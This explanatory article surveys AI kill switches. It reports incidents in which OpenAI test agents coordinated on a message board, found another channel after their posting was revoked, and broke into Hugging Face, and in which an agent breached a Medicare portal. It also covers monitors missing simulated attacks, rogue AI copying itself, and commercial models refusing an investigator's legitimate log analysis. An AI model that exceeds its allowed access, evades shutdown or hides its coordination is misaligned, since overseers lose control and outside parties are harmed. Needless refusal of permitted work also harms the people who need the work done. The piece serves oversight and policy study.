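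OpenAI took 23 days to contain the attack after the June alert. It contacted Hugging Face on 16 July without realising that its own models were behind the break-in, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help revoking some credentials that its agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

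The first serious failure was the decision to continue the test despite a warning. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the test ran until the service failed, as CyberScoop also reports. An alarm during a hacking test is easy to explain away, because the agents are supposed to be hacking something. The incident responders also didn't know about the message board, or didn't see its importance, although another team had observed an agent using it in May.

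The first attempt to stop the agents also failed. After OpenAI revoked their ability to post messages and restarted the tests, the agents found another way to communicate, as Fortune (2026) reports. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Stopping any one agent would therefore have made little difference.

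In another case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if the government could have responded quickly, it couldn't start until it was told about the breach.

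### Faster alarms and better rules

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. An AI system reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI wants shutdown to eventually be fully automatic for severe problems.

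Under this rule, staff need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. That change matters more than an earlier warning would by itself. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but in June an alert two weeks ahead wasn't enough.

The rule could still fail if most alarms are false. If only 1 alarm in 200 is real, someone who dismisses every alarm is right 99.5% of the time, and may get into the habit of dismissing them. A developer can reduce false alarms by making its monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more real problems.

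Monitors already miss many attacks. Axios describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks and ten trials. The monitor failed to catch 20 of the attacks in any trial, and it caught only eight every time. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The simulated attacks come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer models have replaced, so the current figures may be better.

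### Finding and stopping every copy

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

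This was an easy case, because Anthropic obeyed the order and neither model tried to prevent it. Withdrawing a product also may not stop the copies its developer uses internally. The model that did most of the hacking in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so cutting off ChatGPT's users would not have stopped it.

Stopping a model's servers can be simple too. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article from September, quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks such local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. But they work only if people know where the system is running. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue system might copy itself to any server it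 could reach. If cloud companies or governments run copies, each of them has to shut down its copies too.

A model's weights, which are its internal numbers, are much harder to recall once they are openly released. Anyone who downloads them can run the model if they have enough computing power. The developer can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's disks. An off switch inside a local device requires remote access to the device, and the owner can disable the switch, as NEPIC notes.

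One proposal is to build the switch into the chips. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none arrived. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that need a valid licence to operate. Either scheme could stop an open-weight model without anyone having to find it, if the model needed such chips.

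However, chips without the mechanism would keep working, and small models can run on ordinary computers. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all such chips. A fault in the signal, or a hacker who blocked it, could stop every AI service that depended on those chips.

Some switches are more selective. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells one that can stop a single request, a single agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials that agents need. Stopping one agent causes little disruption, so a manager who suspects a problem can act on weaker evidence. But a selective switch is less useful if the manager doesn't know which agents are involved, as was the case at OpenAI in early July.

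### RAND's three last resorts

If a rogue system had already spread around the world, local switches might not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three things the United States could try by itself at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the system threatens a catastrophe, so people would accept very serious harm to stop it.

**Nuclear explosions in space.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse inside by about 90%, and many large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses could also cripple the power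 grids that people need to survive and to fight the system. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet could stop a rogue system from spreading and prevent its copies from coordinating. One approach is to disable the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would be harder, because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and many other essential services. Even if it worked, it would only contain the rogue system, and people would have to remove it without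 using the internet.

**Sending other AI systems after it.** Some programs could copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Others, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, could find the rogue system's copies and delete them. These programs would have whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal its computing power. But strict controls could make the hunter/killer AI too weak to defeat the rogue system, and without those controls it might become a second rogue system. Vermeer considers this option more likely to work than the other two but highly speculative.

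Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should therefore focus on preventing such a crisis and planning together before one happens. He deliberately left out local measures and anything that requires long negotiations, so his conclusion doesn't cover a well-prepared international response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

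### Managing without the service

A shutdown is easier to justify if people have a fallback. Suppose turning a system off for a day would cost £10 million, and leaving a dangerous system running would cost £1 billion. Turning it off is worthwhile if the chance that it's dangerous is above 1%. If a fallback reduces the cost of the outage to £1 million, that threshold falls to 0.1%, so people can act on much weaker evidence.

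The disruption from losing an AI system depends on how people have reorganised their work around it. AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% in the Swedish breast screening trial. If a screening programme cut its radiologists' hours to match and then lost the software, it would need 79% more reading time than it had left (1/0.56 ≈ 1.79). The programme could postpone some appointments while it found more staff, but power grid operators have to match supply to demand from one moment to the next. If an AI system did this for them, they would need another method ready at all times, and staff who regularly practised using it.

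The June order to Anthropic gave some indication of who needed its models most. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again while still restricting Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The order was meant to protect national security, but it had also taken a strong defensive tool away from people who protect important systems. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls (Fortune, 2026).

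A weaker model is often the most practical fallback. The June order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so customers could still use its older ones. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would fall back to the older Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026). This works well if the weaker model can do most of the job and users know what it can't do, but badly if it shares the fault that led to the shutdown or is covered by the same order.

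In the middle of the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, but the commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a fallback model before they need it.

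An open-weight model is a dependable fallback because nobody else can turn it off, but for the same reason, nobody could recall it if it turned out to be dangerous. A hospital or grid operator that wants protection from a sudden shutdown therefore has an incentive to adopt the kind of system that is hardest to shut down.

### Kill-switch proposals in 2026

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the break-in, US representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle (slow down), suspend or shut down those systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports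 that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Throttling could be useful when officials suspect a problem but aren't sure enough to stop a service that many people need.

The bill was still in committee in mid-September. By late November Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An article on Lieu's website also describes the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill that would set national standards for auditing AI developers and reporting possible catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would do more than the first bill to help people notice a problem.

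In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom revived the idea in an executive order on 18 September. He asked experts to consider a switch and independent audits but didn't require a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, reports that a switch might not be technically feasible.

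Newsom nevertheless promoted an AI kill switch in his November policy recommendations, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving AI (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). A shutdown plan is a more modest demand than a single switch, and it could cover all five steps.

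*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The quotation in the title continues "created in the US", which is a fair objection to relying on a national switch. A British switch could cut off British users or data centres, but it couldn't stop a model running in Virginia. It could still protect a British hospital from a faulty system, so the objection is weaker if the switch is meant only for that kind of protection.

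### Who should control the switch?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Hugging Face break-in shows why it matters what gets shut off. An order to stop the test would have caused little disruption and might have prevented the attack, whereas shutting down all of OpenAI's products would have cut off a vast number of users and could still have missed the internal prototype.

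The order to Anthropic raises the same concerns. The government's side said that a trusted partner had got around Fable 5's safeguards and that the model could help make a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible legal basis but no clear standard for its decision. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The defence secretary, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

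Officials could therefore use such a power to punish a company they dislike, whether or not that happened here. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Courts could review each order soon after it took effect, which would discourage abuse without delaying an emergency shutdown. The courts would need a legal standard for this review, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress should supply one.

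Another objection is that the switch itself could cause a disaster, as the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one model, a mistaken shutdown order or a hacker who gained control of the switch could do a lot of damage. Requiring two people to approve each shutdown would reduce this danger but slow the response to a real emergency. Throttling and tested fallbacks would reduce the danger without the same delay.

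The best argument for a legal requirement is that companies have weak incentives to shut down their own systems. Vermeer told Hall that this would hold even if a switch were trivial to build, because shutting down hurts a company's competitive position and its operations. A company that pauses its best model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law can make every company follow the same rule, but only within the country that passes it.

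Some experts also think the word "switch" leads people to expect too much. Axios notes that no single button exists, although Donald Trump has said that we will "always have something to stop them". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to describe a set of measures that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He thinks they will fail unless companies decide in advance how to respond.

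### How much risk a working switch removes

A working switch could remove much of the risk of continuing harm from a single hosted model. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models took only hours, so the main weakness is in noticing problems and deciding what to do. If people notice 90% of dangerous problems in time and make the right decision in 90% of those cases, they will succeed at most 81% of the time, even with a perfect switch and fallback. A rule such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit could therefore help more than better switching technology. This assumes that nobody steals the weights and that the model doesn't copy itself elsewhere.

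An off switch does little today to reduce the risk from a model whose weights are public. Authorities can ask websites to delete the weights and cloud companies to stop running the model, which would make it harder for most people to use, but a determined criminal with a private copy could carry on. Chips that need permission to operate might eventually change this. Until then, the most important decision is whether to release the weights at all. Once they are released, people have to rely on defences outside the model, such as fixing the software flaws it could exploit.

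Switching a system off can't undo harm done before anyone notices, such as data theft or a missile strike. According to Willison, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours and copied private code. OpenAI didn't begin containing the attack until a week after the break-in ended. Faster detection can reduce this kind of harm, but the surest protection is to restrict a system's access before turning it on.
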